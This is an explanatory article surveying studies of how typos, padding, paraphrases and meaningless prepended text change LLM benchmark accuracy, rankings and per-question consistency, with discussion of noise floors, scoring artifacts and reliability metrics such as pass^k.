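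Word-level changes hurt all eight models by similar amounts, whatever their size. Claude lost 6.5 points from inserted runs of spaces and 4.3 from typos, while GPT-5 lost 9.3 from typos. Kodavali and Singh also found that typos lower small open models' accuracy on MMLU, more so as the typing gets worse, with no clear benefit from a larger model. Combined changes did more damage in Brittlebench, where some pairs of perturbations applied in succession lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score by about 45 points.

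The two tasks with free-form answers produced the most extreme results. Llama 3.3 70B solved 47.6% of the programming tasks in their original form and 1.8% after word-level changes. It copied broken names such as "numbe r" from the prompt into its programs, which then did not run. This is weak evidence of how well the model handles careless typing, because the exact spelling of a name is part of a program's content. On the school mathematics problems, padding lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while added context raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 53.8% to 65.6%.

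Perturbations lower some models' scores more than others, so they can change the ranking. A single perturbation altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. The researchers measured the size of these changes with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. Swapping two neighbours among six models lowers it to 0.94. Averaged over the benchmarks, the correlation was 0.91 with spaces around punctuation, 0.82 with typos (about the same as three swaps between neighbours) and 0.63 with line breaks at the ends of the prompt.

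According to the brittleness scores, wording accounts for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and over a quarter in Claude and GPT-5. The MMLU and GPQA exams had scores above one half. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now have similar knowledge of this material, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. On GPQA, whose questions are very hard, guessing could also produce a high score, because a model that guesses will switch between right and wrong answers whatever the wording.

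### Single runs and worst cases

The models answered each altered question only once. In the four-item example, a model that gets an item right half the time could just as well produce the row 1100 in four attempts at one unchanged wording, and the calculation would still attribute the variance to wording. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and call their wording component an upper bound. In their results, adding five spaces at each end of the prompt raised Claude's accuracy by 1.5 points, almost as much as the 1.6 points it lost with the worst kind of added context. If meaningless spaces can change the average that much, the 1.6-point loss may also be due to chance.

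Such a test needs a noise floor, the amount of apparent change that random sampling alone would produce. Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) at the business-software company ServiceNow measured one in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*. They gave 11 models office tasks such as summarising a support chat. They sent each prompt twice without changes, then compared the original with versions that had altered spelling, punctuation, spacing, capitals, tone or phrasing. Their score starts at 100 and loses a point for every 1% of cases in which both the content and the rated quality of the response changed.

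The 11 models averaged 94.3 with identical prompts and 85.5 with the small edits, so 5.7 of the 14.5 points missing after an edit were already missing without one. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the test, scored 93.3 and 90.7, so nearly three quarters of its apparent sensitivity was noise. A robustness figure can therefore be misleading without a rerun of the identical prompts. These proportions don't carry over directly to Brittlebench, because a free summary can vary in far more ways than a choice among four letters.

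Reporting the most damaging perturbation in each group also makes the losses look larger. Averaged over all six word-level changes, Claude lost 3.2 points and GPT-5 lost 5.5, compared with 6.5 and 9.3 in the worst case. The worst case is useful for judging how much a model can lose, but choosing it also favors results made worse by random error. If six changes had no real effect and each score had a random error of one point, the worst of the six would on average appear to lower the score by about 1.3 points. The word-level group has six changes and the others have three, so it has more chances to produce a bad result.

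The two commercial models date from 2025. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, partly because many evaluators do the same to save money. Its losses are therefore a poor guide to what it can do when it reasons at length, or to the models that have since replaced it.

### Step-by-step reasoning and broken words

A model that reasons before answering might first reconstruct a garbled question. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, deleted words and extra spaces. Its accuracy fell 2.79 points (from 92.00% to 89.21%) when it answered directly and 2.38 points (from 93.02% to 90.64%) when it reasoned step by step. Reasoning reduced the loss by 0.41 points, a statistically significant but very small difference. The changes also affected the written reasoning, which a second model rated slightly lower on the altered questions.

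These accuracies are much higher than Claude's 78.6% in the table. The reasoning analysis pools individual questions, so MMLU, with its thousands of questions, counts for much more than a small exam. The analysis also leaves out every question for which the software could not read an answer.

Reasoning made a newer model, GPT-5.4, more sensitive to typos. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced one letter with a neighbouring key in 10% of the words, a much milder change than Brittlebench's. Across four benchmarks of reading, common sense and mathematics, GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points with reasoning switched off and 14.7 points at a high reasoning setting, although it scored about 91% on clean text either way. The samples for this model were small and the tasks differ from Brittlebench's, so the two studies do not settle whether reasoning helps or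 harms, but neither supports relying on it to compensate for typos.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to how models split text into tokens. A familiar word usually forms one or a few common tokens, and a misspelling breaks it into rare fragments. To separate this from the effect of a longer prompt, they also inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", which add tokens without breaking any words. On GSM8K, the open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean text, 84.0% with fillers, 70.6% with wrong keys and 56.9% with swapped letters. In another experiment, accuracy fell by 21.0 points when they corrupted the relevant part of a problem and by 2.5 points when they corrupted an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Running a spellchecker first did not reliably help, because it sometimes replaced a garbled word with the wrong real word.

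Some of these losses occur because the typo changes the problem itself, so they aren't failures of robustness. When swapped characters fell on a number in a GSM8K problem, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when they fell elsewhere. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, and a model that then calculates with 84 is following the problem as written. Brittlebench avoids this because its typo program doesn't change equations or mathematical expressions.

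### Does rigid scoring create the sensitivity?

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from errors in reading the models' answers, which can make a model look erratic. They gave seven models the same questions from six benchmarks in 12 prompt templates, which differed in their instructions, in the labels of the options (letters or numbers) and in how they asked for a response.

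Brittlebench compared two ways of scoring the multiple-choice exams. Log-likelihood scoring takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, as in the original MMLU procedure, and ignores what the model would have written. If a template leads the model to start with "The correct answer is", the probability of a bare "B" at that point may reveal little about its choice. The other method uses a judge model to compare the response with a reference answer, much as in answer matching.

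The difference was greatest for Gemma-2, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25%, which is chance level, to 90%, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28 over the 12 templates. With a judge model, its average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged accuracies, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation and is probably a typo for 0.017.) For the four open models, using a judge raised the rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

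Careful scoring does not need a judge model. On MATH, a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's. Better scoring did not remove all the instability, though. On GPQA Diamond, it raised the rank correlation for the four open models from 0.15 to only 0.50. Individual answers can also change while the average stays steady. When human graders marked 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, the verdict was the same every time for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond.

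Brittlebench does not use log-likelihood scoring, so that part of the objection does not apply. The model may write freely, but it must put its chosen letter in a marked answer field. A program reads only that field, so a correct answer anywhere else counts as wrong. This leaves Brittlebench open to the part of the objection about rigid extraction.

The padding results look least reliable. With quotation marks around the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B fell to 21.9%, roughly the level of guessing. When the prompt also contained solved examples, it fell to 10.7%, far below guessing. A model that simply didn't know the answers would score close to chance, so many of its responses probably had no readable letter in the required place. The headline loss of 21% is therefore the figure that most needs checking. The rankings are affected too, since quotation marks and line breaks changed the order of the models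 more than anything else did.

The mathematics results raise a similar doubt. Llama 3.3 70B solved 53.8% of the original GSM8K problems in Brittlebench, while Zhu and colleagues report 95% on a sample of 100 GSM8K problems. A gap that wide must come mostly from differences in how the two teams prompted and scored the model. If Brittlebench's baseline misses many correct answers, the 11.8-point gain from added context may only mean that more answers became readable.

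The objection is weaker against the word-level losses of Claude and GPT-5. Hua and colleagues did not test typos, and even a lenient grader would mark a wrong letter as wrong. The analysis of Claude's reasoning is more direct evidence, because it excluded unreadable answers and still showed losses of 2.79 and 2.38 points. Typos can still affect the format of an answer, however. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that single-character typos in legal questions lowered the accuracy of three models by different amounts. GPT-4.1 nano began several of its answers with "Likely a typo...", although the prompt had asked for the letter alone. A strict grading program could mark such an answer wrong even if the right letter followed. Regrading Brittlebench's responses with a judge model would show how much of each loss remains.

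Judge models are themselves sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) takes up Hua and colleagues' argument and examines how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models chose the better of two responses under two equivalent sets of instructions. One judge's majority verdict was the same under both sets for eight of ten questions, and the other's for seven. However, choosing the better response is a less constrained task than comparing one with a reference answer. When Hua and colleagues replaced their judge with one from another company, the accuracies hardly changed.

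Evidence from inside the models also suggests that some sensitivity is real. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) followed pairs of prompts with the same meaning through the layers of small open models (up to four billion parameters). The internal representations of the two prompts moved further apart from layer to layer, so the models gave the next token different probabilities. This difference may not change the answer unless two options are nearly tied.

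### Studies that found more stability

Rankings changed in 63% of cases, which suggests that leaderboards are fragile. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reached a less worrying conclusion about paraphrases. They had GPT-4o mini write five new versions of each of about 53,000 questions from six exams, including MMLU and ARC, while keeping the answer options and their order the same. They then gave the new versions to 34 models.

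On every exam, the rankings before and after paraphrasing had a Kendall's τ above 0.9. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it, so 0.9 means that 5% of pairs reversed. The contrast with Brittlebench is partly due to how changes are counted. Brittlebench's 63% includes cases where only two neighbouring models swap, whereas 28 of the 561 pairs among these 34 models could reverse with τ still at about 0.9. The 34 models were also much further apart, with average accuracies from 24% to 87%, which makes their order harder to change. A high τ therefore gives a buyer little assurance that two closely matched models will keep their order.

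Accuracy was less stable. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on paraphrased questions than on the originals, five stayed about the same and one improved. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that the models had seen some of the original questions in training, though the tendency for older exams to show larger effects was not statistically significant. Faulty paraphrases may also have contributed, because the researchers had not yet checked them by hand. They had also told GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments, which could spoil items in HellaSwag, one of the six exams, where the question is an unfinished passage and the answer is its continuation.

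The study took the most probable token as the model's answer, which is close to the scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise. This scoring is less risky here because the instructions and the format of the options never changed. But six of the weakest models had almost identical scores on each exam, near the level of guessing. This suggests that they picked the same option number for every question, which would make them look perfectly consistent. More consistent models tended to be less accurate among the smaller models, but more accurate among the larger ones.

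People asking health questions may be tired or ill, so errors are likely. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, cites an estimate that about 14% of health search queries contain typos. The study, published in *JMIR AI*, added typos, replaced words with others that sound alike, or deleted words. The tasks were detecting the emotion in a tweet, sorting medical abstracts by disease, and answering questions about a patient's notes. The models were a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a much older kind of medical language model that the researchers trained for the classification tasks.

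Performance improved or stayed stable in 151 of 270 cases (56%). Deleting words did the most harm, as expected, since it can remove information the answer depends on. Performance fell by more than half in 15 cases, 12 of which involved the GPT model. Joshi concludes that language models are quite robust to common typing errors.

That conclusion depends heavily on the definition of "stable", which covers any fall of less than 5% of the original score. By the same standard, Claude Opus 4.5 would be stable or improved under 12 of Brittlebench's 15 changes, and GPT-5 under five. For Claude, then, the two studies differ more in what they count as stable than in what they found. A loss of three points is minor to a clinic that wants a usable tool, but it is enough to reorder closely matched models on a leaderboard.

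Some of the improvements are also doubtful. One abstract in the health study described cancer of the gallbladder. The answer key listed it under digestive diseases, while the model classified it as a neoplasm (a tumour). When typos damaged the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model switched to the answer in the key and was marked correct. Its original answer was medically reasonable, and the typos had only hidden the words that supported it.

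## Answers that change while the average stays the same

The most damaging paraphrases in Brittlebench lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 0.4 points. The average would be the same whether Claude answered almost every question as before or got many newly wrong and nearly as many newly right. Two studies from July 2026 tracked individual questions, and both found far more changed answers than one would expect from the averages.

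### Nonsense before the question

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put meaningless text in front of exam questions. They made up 10,000 pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters such as "nwz" and "grfogdm", and built ten texts of 10,000 tokens each from them. The model received one of these texts as a separate message before the question. Because the text is meaningless, it should not affect the answer.

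Eight models took samples of up to 500 questions from four tests: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model answered every question 20 times without a text and 20 times with one, using each of the ten texts twice. The share of correct answers to a question estimates the model's chance of getting it right. A judge model picked out the final answer from each response, so Hua and colleagues' objection to rigid scoring largely does not apply here.

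GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four tests, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. Results on individual questions changed much more, in both directions. GPT-5.4 correctly named Liverpool as the runner-up in a Champions League group without the text, but named Napoli with it. On a question about the lowest price at which a manufacturer avoids a short-term loss, GPT-5.4 wrongly counted overhead costs without the text and answered correctly with the text.

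### Instability and worst-tail degradation

Let $s_{i0}$ be the model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly without added text, and $s_{ij}$ its chance with text $j$. With $M$ texts, the change for that question is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

Instability is the average size of these changes, ignoring whether they are gains or losses. Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the 10% of questions that lost the most. An invented test of ten questions shows how the two differ from average accuracy:

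| Question | Correct without text | Correct with text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | −60 |
| B | 40% | 80% | +40 |
| C | 50% | 70% | +20 |
| Each of the other seven | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Average accuracy is 60% in both conditions, because the loss on A equals the combined gains on B and C. Instability is (60 + 40 + 20) / 10, or 12 points. The worst 10% is only question A, so worst-tail degradation is 60 points.

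Both measures can miss changes that cancel out within a question, because $\Delta_i$ is an average over the ten texts. If five texts make a question easier and five make it equally harder, the question counts as stable.

### Subtracting the noise floor

Both measures would be above zero even if the text had no effect, as in ServiceNow's test with identical prompts. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right under any conditions. The share of correct answers in two sets of 20 will still differ by about 13 percentage points on average, purely by chance. Instability counts that difference as a change, whether accuracy rises or falls. Chance affects worst-tail degradation even more, because this measure selects the questions with the largest apparent losses, including those where the model happened to do worse.

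Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise floor from the answers given without any added text. For each question, they draw answers at random from the 20 and treat some as the baseline and others as if they had followed the ten texts. All the answers come from the same condition, so any difference between the groups must be due to chance. They calculate both measures on this simulated experiment, repeat it 1,000 times, and subtract the average of each measure from its observed value.

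Subtracting the noise floor removes more than half of the observed degradation on both benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.5's observed worst-tail degradation was 20.6 points and its noise floor was 10.6, which leaves 10.0. On Humanity's Last Exam, the floor accounted for 12.6 of the 16.9 points observed.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting an average floor is only an approximate correction. As a check, they split each model's answers in half, used one half to find the worst 10% of questions, and measured the loss on the other half. A loss that arose by chance in the first half should not recur in the second. This method gave a larger loss than subtraction in 31 of 32 cases, including 12.0 instead of 10.0 for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro. The reported losses are therefore unlikely to be leftover noise.

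Repeated answers are also useful for ordinary comparisons between models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when two models take the same test, the randomness in their answers usually adds more uncertainty to the gap between their scores than the choice of questions does. Averaging over several answers per question can remove much of the uncertainty caused by this randomness.

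### How much the models changed

The table shows MMLU-Pro results in percentage points, with the noise floor subtracted from the last two columns. The models ran with reasoning off, or at its lowest setting if it could not be turned off.

| Model | Accuracy without text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
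| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case of gains and losses cancelling out. Its average did not change, but it lost almost 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. For every model, scores on most questions hardly changed. The 10% of questions that gained most and the 10% that lost most account for 88.3% of all the change.

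The highest figures come from GPQA Diamond. Mistral Large 3 had a worst-tail degradation of 53.2 points there, while its average fell by only 3.0. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability, 13.6 points, but its average also rose by 8.5, so an ordinary accuracy score would have shown a change. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models without reasoning, with instability of at most 4.9 points and worst-tail degradation of at most 12.2 on any of the four tests.

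A model can also have low instability because it answered few questions correctly to begin with. GPT-4.1 has an instability of 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, but its initial accuracy was only 3.8%.

Testing stability separately from accuracy is useful because models with similar accuracy can have very different stability. In Zhang and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are one point apart on MMLU-Pro, but GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation is more than twice as high. The two measures can still be closely related. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that accuracy explains 92.4% of the differences in robustness across its models and datasets. Part of that relationship is arithmetic, because a model that gets nearly everything right has few answers left that could vary.

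Training that improves accuracy can reduce stability. Google's open model Gemma 4 12B scored 58.5% on MMLU before the final training stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and 78.5% after them. Its worst-tail degradation also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Random sampling can't explain this result, because for open models the researchers read the probability of the correct option directly instead of sampling answers.

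### Each model has its own weak questions

Different models have trouble with largely different questions, so developers cannot find the difficult ones once and treat them with care in every model. Zhang and colleagues compared the changes $\Delta_i$ between every pair of models and found an average correlation of 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Of the 50 MMLU-Pro questions that lost most in one model, only about eight were also among the 50 that lost most in another, compared with the five expected by chance.

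Noisy measurements can hide a real correlation, so the researchers also compared two random halves of each model's own answers. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73, so each model's weak questions are fairly stable. If the true correlation between two models were 0.30, the measured correlation would still have been at least 0.22.

Predicting which answers will change is difficult. Answers to questions that judge models flagged as ambiguous were no more likely to change than others. Answers tended to change more on questions where the model already wavered without the text, but the correlation was modest (0.21), and wavering did not predict whether the text would help or harm.

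### Text length and reasoning effort

Ten tokens of nonsense text, about three pseudo-words, were enough to cause measurable instability. For GPT-5.4, worst-tail degradation kept growing as the text grew from 10 to 10,000 tokens, while for GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100. Length also changed which questions were affected. In GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A test with a short text would therefore miss most of the questions that a long one affects.

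At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 wrote an average of only about 130 tokens of reasoning per question on MMLU-Pro. This raised its accuracy from 81.2% to 87.9% and closed most of its gap in stability with GPT-5.5. Increasing the effort from medium to high did not further reduce worst-tail degradation in either model. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA, where the errors are mostly wrong facts.

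One of the published examples suggests why reasoning helps. Asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9, GPT-5.4 answered "A. 19" before doing the calculation, both with and without the nonsense. Without the nonsense, it then calculated 20 and corrected its choice, but with the nonsense it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. A model that calculates first is less likely to start from a wrong answer, so the main figures probably overstate the risk for users who leave reasoning on.

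### Is meaningless text a fair test?

Zhang and colleagues put 21,000 characters of gibberish before questions because it contains no facts that could help or mislead the model, but people don't use chatbots this way. They repeated the experiment on GPT-5.4 with random real tokens, unrelated web pages and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other exam questions. All three caused instability, and the earlier exam questions, the most natural of the four kinds of text, caused the most on both tests in this comparison. The affected questions partly overlapped, with average correlations between kinds of text of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. These results answer much of the objection that gibberish is unrealistic, but irrelevant material in real use often concerns the same subject as the question, and random web pages don't test that.

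It is less certain that irrelevance itself causes the changes. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows why tests need a harmless paraphrase as a further control. Changing the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of the answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, which was not a significant difference. Without the paraphrase result, the first figure would look like gender bias. In another experiment, with two Llama models, edits to a patient's description had an effect beyond sampling noise in 14 of 24 comparisons. Only two of those 14 effects were also larger than the effect of a harmless paraphrase, though the tests against noise and against paraphrase used different statistics.

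A noise floor can show that a change to the prompt affected the answers, but not which feature of the change was responsible. Since three pseudo-words already have an effect, Zhang and colleagues may partly be measuring sensitivity to any edit. The cause hardly matters to someone who only needs the same answer every time, but it does to a developer who wants to fix the problem by teaching a model to ignore irrelevant text.

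### The same question in several wordings

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrases, which people produce all the time. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500 (a subset of MATH), following hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a formal tone". A program discarded versions that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1 mini then checked that each version asked for the same information, and a smaller language model checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs, and their agreement with this process ranged from 92.4% of cases for GSM8K to 98.0% for TruthfulQA.

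Thirteen models answered in their own words at temperature 0. Four were OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and nine were open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On the two factual tests, judge models marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Average accuracy across all wordings was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. Accuracy on the original wording also remained a good guide to how the models compare overall, consistent with the stable rankings Lunardi and colleagues found.

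Faghih and colleagues compared the verdict on each question's original wording with the most common verdict across all its wordings. GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA was 38.3% by the first method and 38.4% by the second. However, 11.3% of the questions it had answered correctly in the original wording became wrong or unanswered under the most common verdict, and 7.2% of the others became correct. These two groups made up 4.3% and 4.4% of the whole test, so almost 9% of all questions switched between correct and not correct, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 points.

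The widely quoted maximum, a changed verdict on over 23% of questions, comes from two very small models. Qwen3-0.6B switched between right and wrong answers on 23.3% of the MATH-500 problems. Qwen3-1.7B's verdict changed on 23.1% of the TruthfulQA questions while its accuracy stayed exactly the same, but about half of those changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.

Up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting verdicts. The highest share was for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, though the study's more detailed results imply about 65% for the same model and test.

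### Accuracy on any wording and on every wording

Faghih and colleagues place a model's accuracy between an upper and a lower limit. Accuracy on any wording is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in at least one wording. Accuracy on every wording is the share that it answers correctly in all of them. If $c_{ij}$ is 1 when the model gets question $i$ right in wording $j$, and 0 when it does not, then for $N$ questions

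$$A_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j c_{ij} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{every}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_j c_{ij}$$

Accuracy on any wording and accuracy on every wording resemble pass@k and pass^k, but they use different wordings instead of repeated attempts. In the earlier example, a model answered four items in four wordings each, with the results 1111, 1100, 1110 and 0000. Its average accuracy is 56%. It got three items right in at least one wording, so its accuracy on any wording is 75%, and it got one item right in all four, so its accuracy on every wording is 25%.

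| Model | SimpleQA: original | Any | Every | TruthfulQA: original | Any | Every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 31.0% | 7.6% | 56.6% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.7% | 22.5% | 8.4% | 70.6% | 82.0% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.2% | 8.7% | 1.6% | 65.2% | 75.5% | 44.1% |

GPT-4o leads GPT-4.1 mini by four points on SimpleQA in the original wording, but not when a model must answer every wording of a question correctly to get credit. This measure can penalise a cautious model because a single abstention counts the same as a false answer. GPT-4o declined to answer more than half of the questions, while GPT-4.1 mini declined fewer than 5%.

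Faghih and colleagues interpret a correct answer to at least one wording of a question as a sign that the model has the knowledge but does not always retrieve it, because a model is unlikely to guess the answer to an open-ended question. This argument is convincing when there are thousands of possible answers, but weaker for the Champions League question, because a group has only four teams and a guessing model gets another chance with each wording.

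They also tried to recover this knowledge by having models paraphrase a question themselves before answering. Six of seven models gave more correct answers on a sample from SimpleQA, but often many more incorrect ones too. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its incorrect ones from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it abstained much less. For GPT-4.1, correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no increase in errors.

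### How far to trust the paraphrase results

The share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording can only stay the same or fall as a test adds wordings. If a model has a 95% chance of being right on each wording, independently of the others, it will get every wording of a question right 77% of the time with five wordings and 63% of the time with nine. The figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of wordings, and it can only be compared between models that answered the same sets. Faghih and colleagues accept that a finite set cannot cover everything people might write, and describe their results as a lower limit on instability.

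They also repeated the GSM8K test with stricter checks on the paraphrases, which cut the average number of paraphrases per question from 8.44 to 7.30 or 4.37, depending on the second judge model. The gap between any and every wording remained large. But with GPT-5 as the second judge, the share of questions with a changed verdict fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and by about half for GPT-4.1 mini, so faulty paraphrases probably caused some of the original changes.

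One faulty paraphrase can make a model fail a whole set. If 7.6% of the GSM8K paraphrases were faulty, as the human reviewers' disagreements suggest, and the faults were spread at random, about half of the sets would contain at least one. For TruthfulQA, with eight paraphrases per question, the same calculation gives roughly 15%. Not every faulty paraphrase leads to a wrong answer, but faulty paraphrases partly explain the low scores for answering every wording correctly.

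The study also doesn't measure how much answers vary when the wording stays the same. Faghih and colleagues avoided random sampling so that any variation would come from the wording, but outputs can differ even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines found this for a single request, and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports it for longer conversations. Some of the disagreement may therefore not be caused by the rewording.

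None of the 13 models is recent. Within the Qwen3 family, the researchers found that larger models and models that reason at length were more consistent on average, which suggests that newer systems would do better. For Qwen3-32B, reasoning raised accuracy on every wording of TruthfulQA from 44.1% to 69.8%. It did not help on SimpleQA, where the share of questions with a changed verdict rose from 15.0% to 20.5%. Zhang and colleagues tested newer models and still found answers that changed, but they did not test paraphrases, so the exact GPT-4.1 figures should not be applied to its successors.

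### What one correct answer is worth

When GPT-4.1 answered a SimpleQA question correctly in its original wording, the majority verdict across all wordings was also correct 89% of the time. The model was right on every wording for only about two thirds of those questions. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 94% and about three quarters. One correct answer is therefore good evidence that a model will usually answer that question correctly, but much weaker evidence that it will do so for every phrasing.

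A shop that tests its chatbot with "How long do I have to send back shoes I bought online?" can't rely on a single correct reply, because customers will ask in hundreds of ways. It should try several wordings, preceded by the kind of conversation that would normally come first, and repeat the test whenever it changes models, since the new model will probably fail on different questions. A customer who doesn't know the answer can also ask twice in different words. If the chatbot replies 14 days and then 30, at least one reply is wrong, but if it replies 30 both times, it may have made the same mistake twice.

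## Getting easy questions right every time: Humanity's First Exam

Many of the questions in the nonsense-text and paraphrase experiments would be hard for people too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, uses questions that most people find easy. It tested 18 models and measured the share of questions each model answered correctly on every attempt. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder benchmark.

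### Simple questions in families of four

One published prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count the mugs at the front without steam, of which there are four. Another shows a neon sign, and the model has to list, in order, the colour of the third letter of each word. The correct answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue.

The exam has 544 prompts. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 with a picture and 228 in text alone. The prompts form 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that each family has a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the underlying logic. Changing the objects can change the correct answer, so a family is broader than the paraphrase sets of Faghih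 and colleagues.

To find out which skills to test, Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on X and Reddit after the release of new models. They put together 500 trial prompts from such posts, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams, and sorted them into 23 separate skills. Then they wrote new seed prompts, which had to meet three conditions:

- The prompt tests a single skill, so that a failure points to a particular weakness.
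- At least one of five models gets it wrong at least once in four attempts. The five were GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two versions of Google's Gemini 3.1 (Pro and Flash-Lite).
- Reviewers agree that the task is easy to explain, that people can solve it without expertise, and that it would look absurd for a leading model to fail it.

This produced 321 seeds, and the finished exam uses 136 of them. Those 136 cover 20 of the 23 skills. Thirteen families test whether a model can follow restrictions on its answer, but only three test arithmetic and only two test cause and effect. Four people also attempted the seeds. Faisal reports that each seed in the final set was answered correctly by at least three of them, and that their average accuracy was 90.8%.

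### Sixteen correct answers

The main measure, family pass^4, extends pass^k from repeated attempts at one prompt to repeated attempts at a whole family of prompts. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly in all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

The models answered each prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code. Yao and colleagues' formula for pass^k can use all six answers. If $c_j$ of the six answers to prompt $j$ are correct, the estimated chance of 16 correct answers in a family is

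$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

By this estimate, a model that gets 23 of the 24 answers right earns only a third of the credit for that family. The prompt it answered wrongly once has five correct answers, from which four can be chosen in five ways, compared with 15 ways if all six were correct.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% on whole families, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on both measures, with 97.8% on single attempts. On whole families, Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

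Kelly and colleagues also report family pass@4, which gives credit for solving a family at least once. The top five models all reached 100%. Their Family Reliability Gap is family pass@4 minus family pass^4, and it ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across the 18 models. Family pass@4 was between 98.5% and 100% for 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including the best and the worst, so for them the gap is nearly equal to 100 minus family pass^4.

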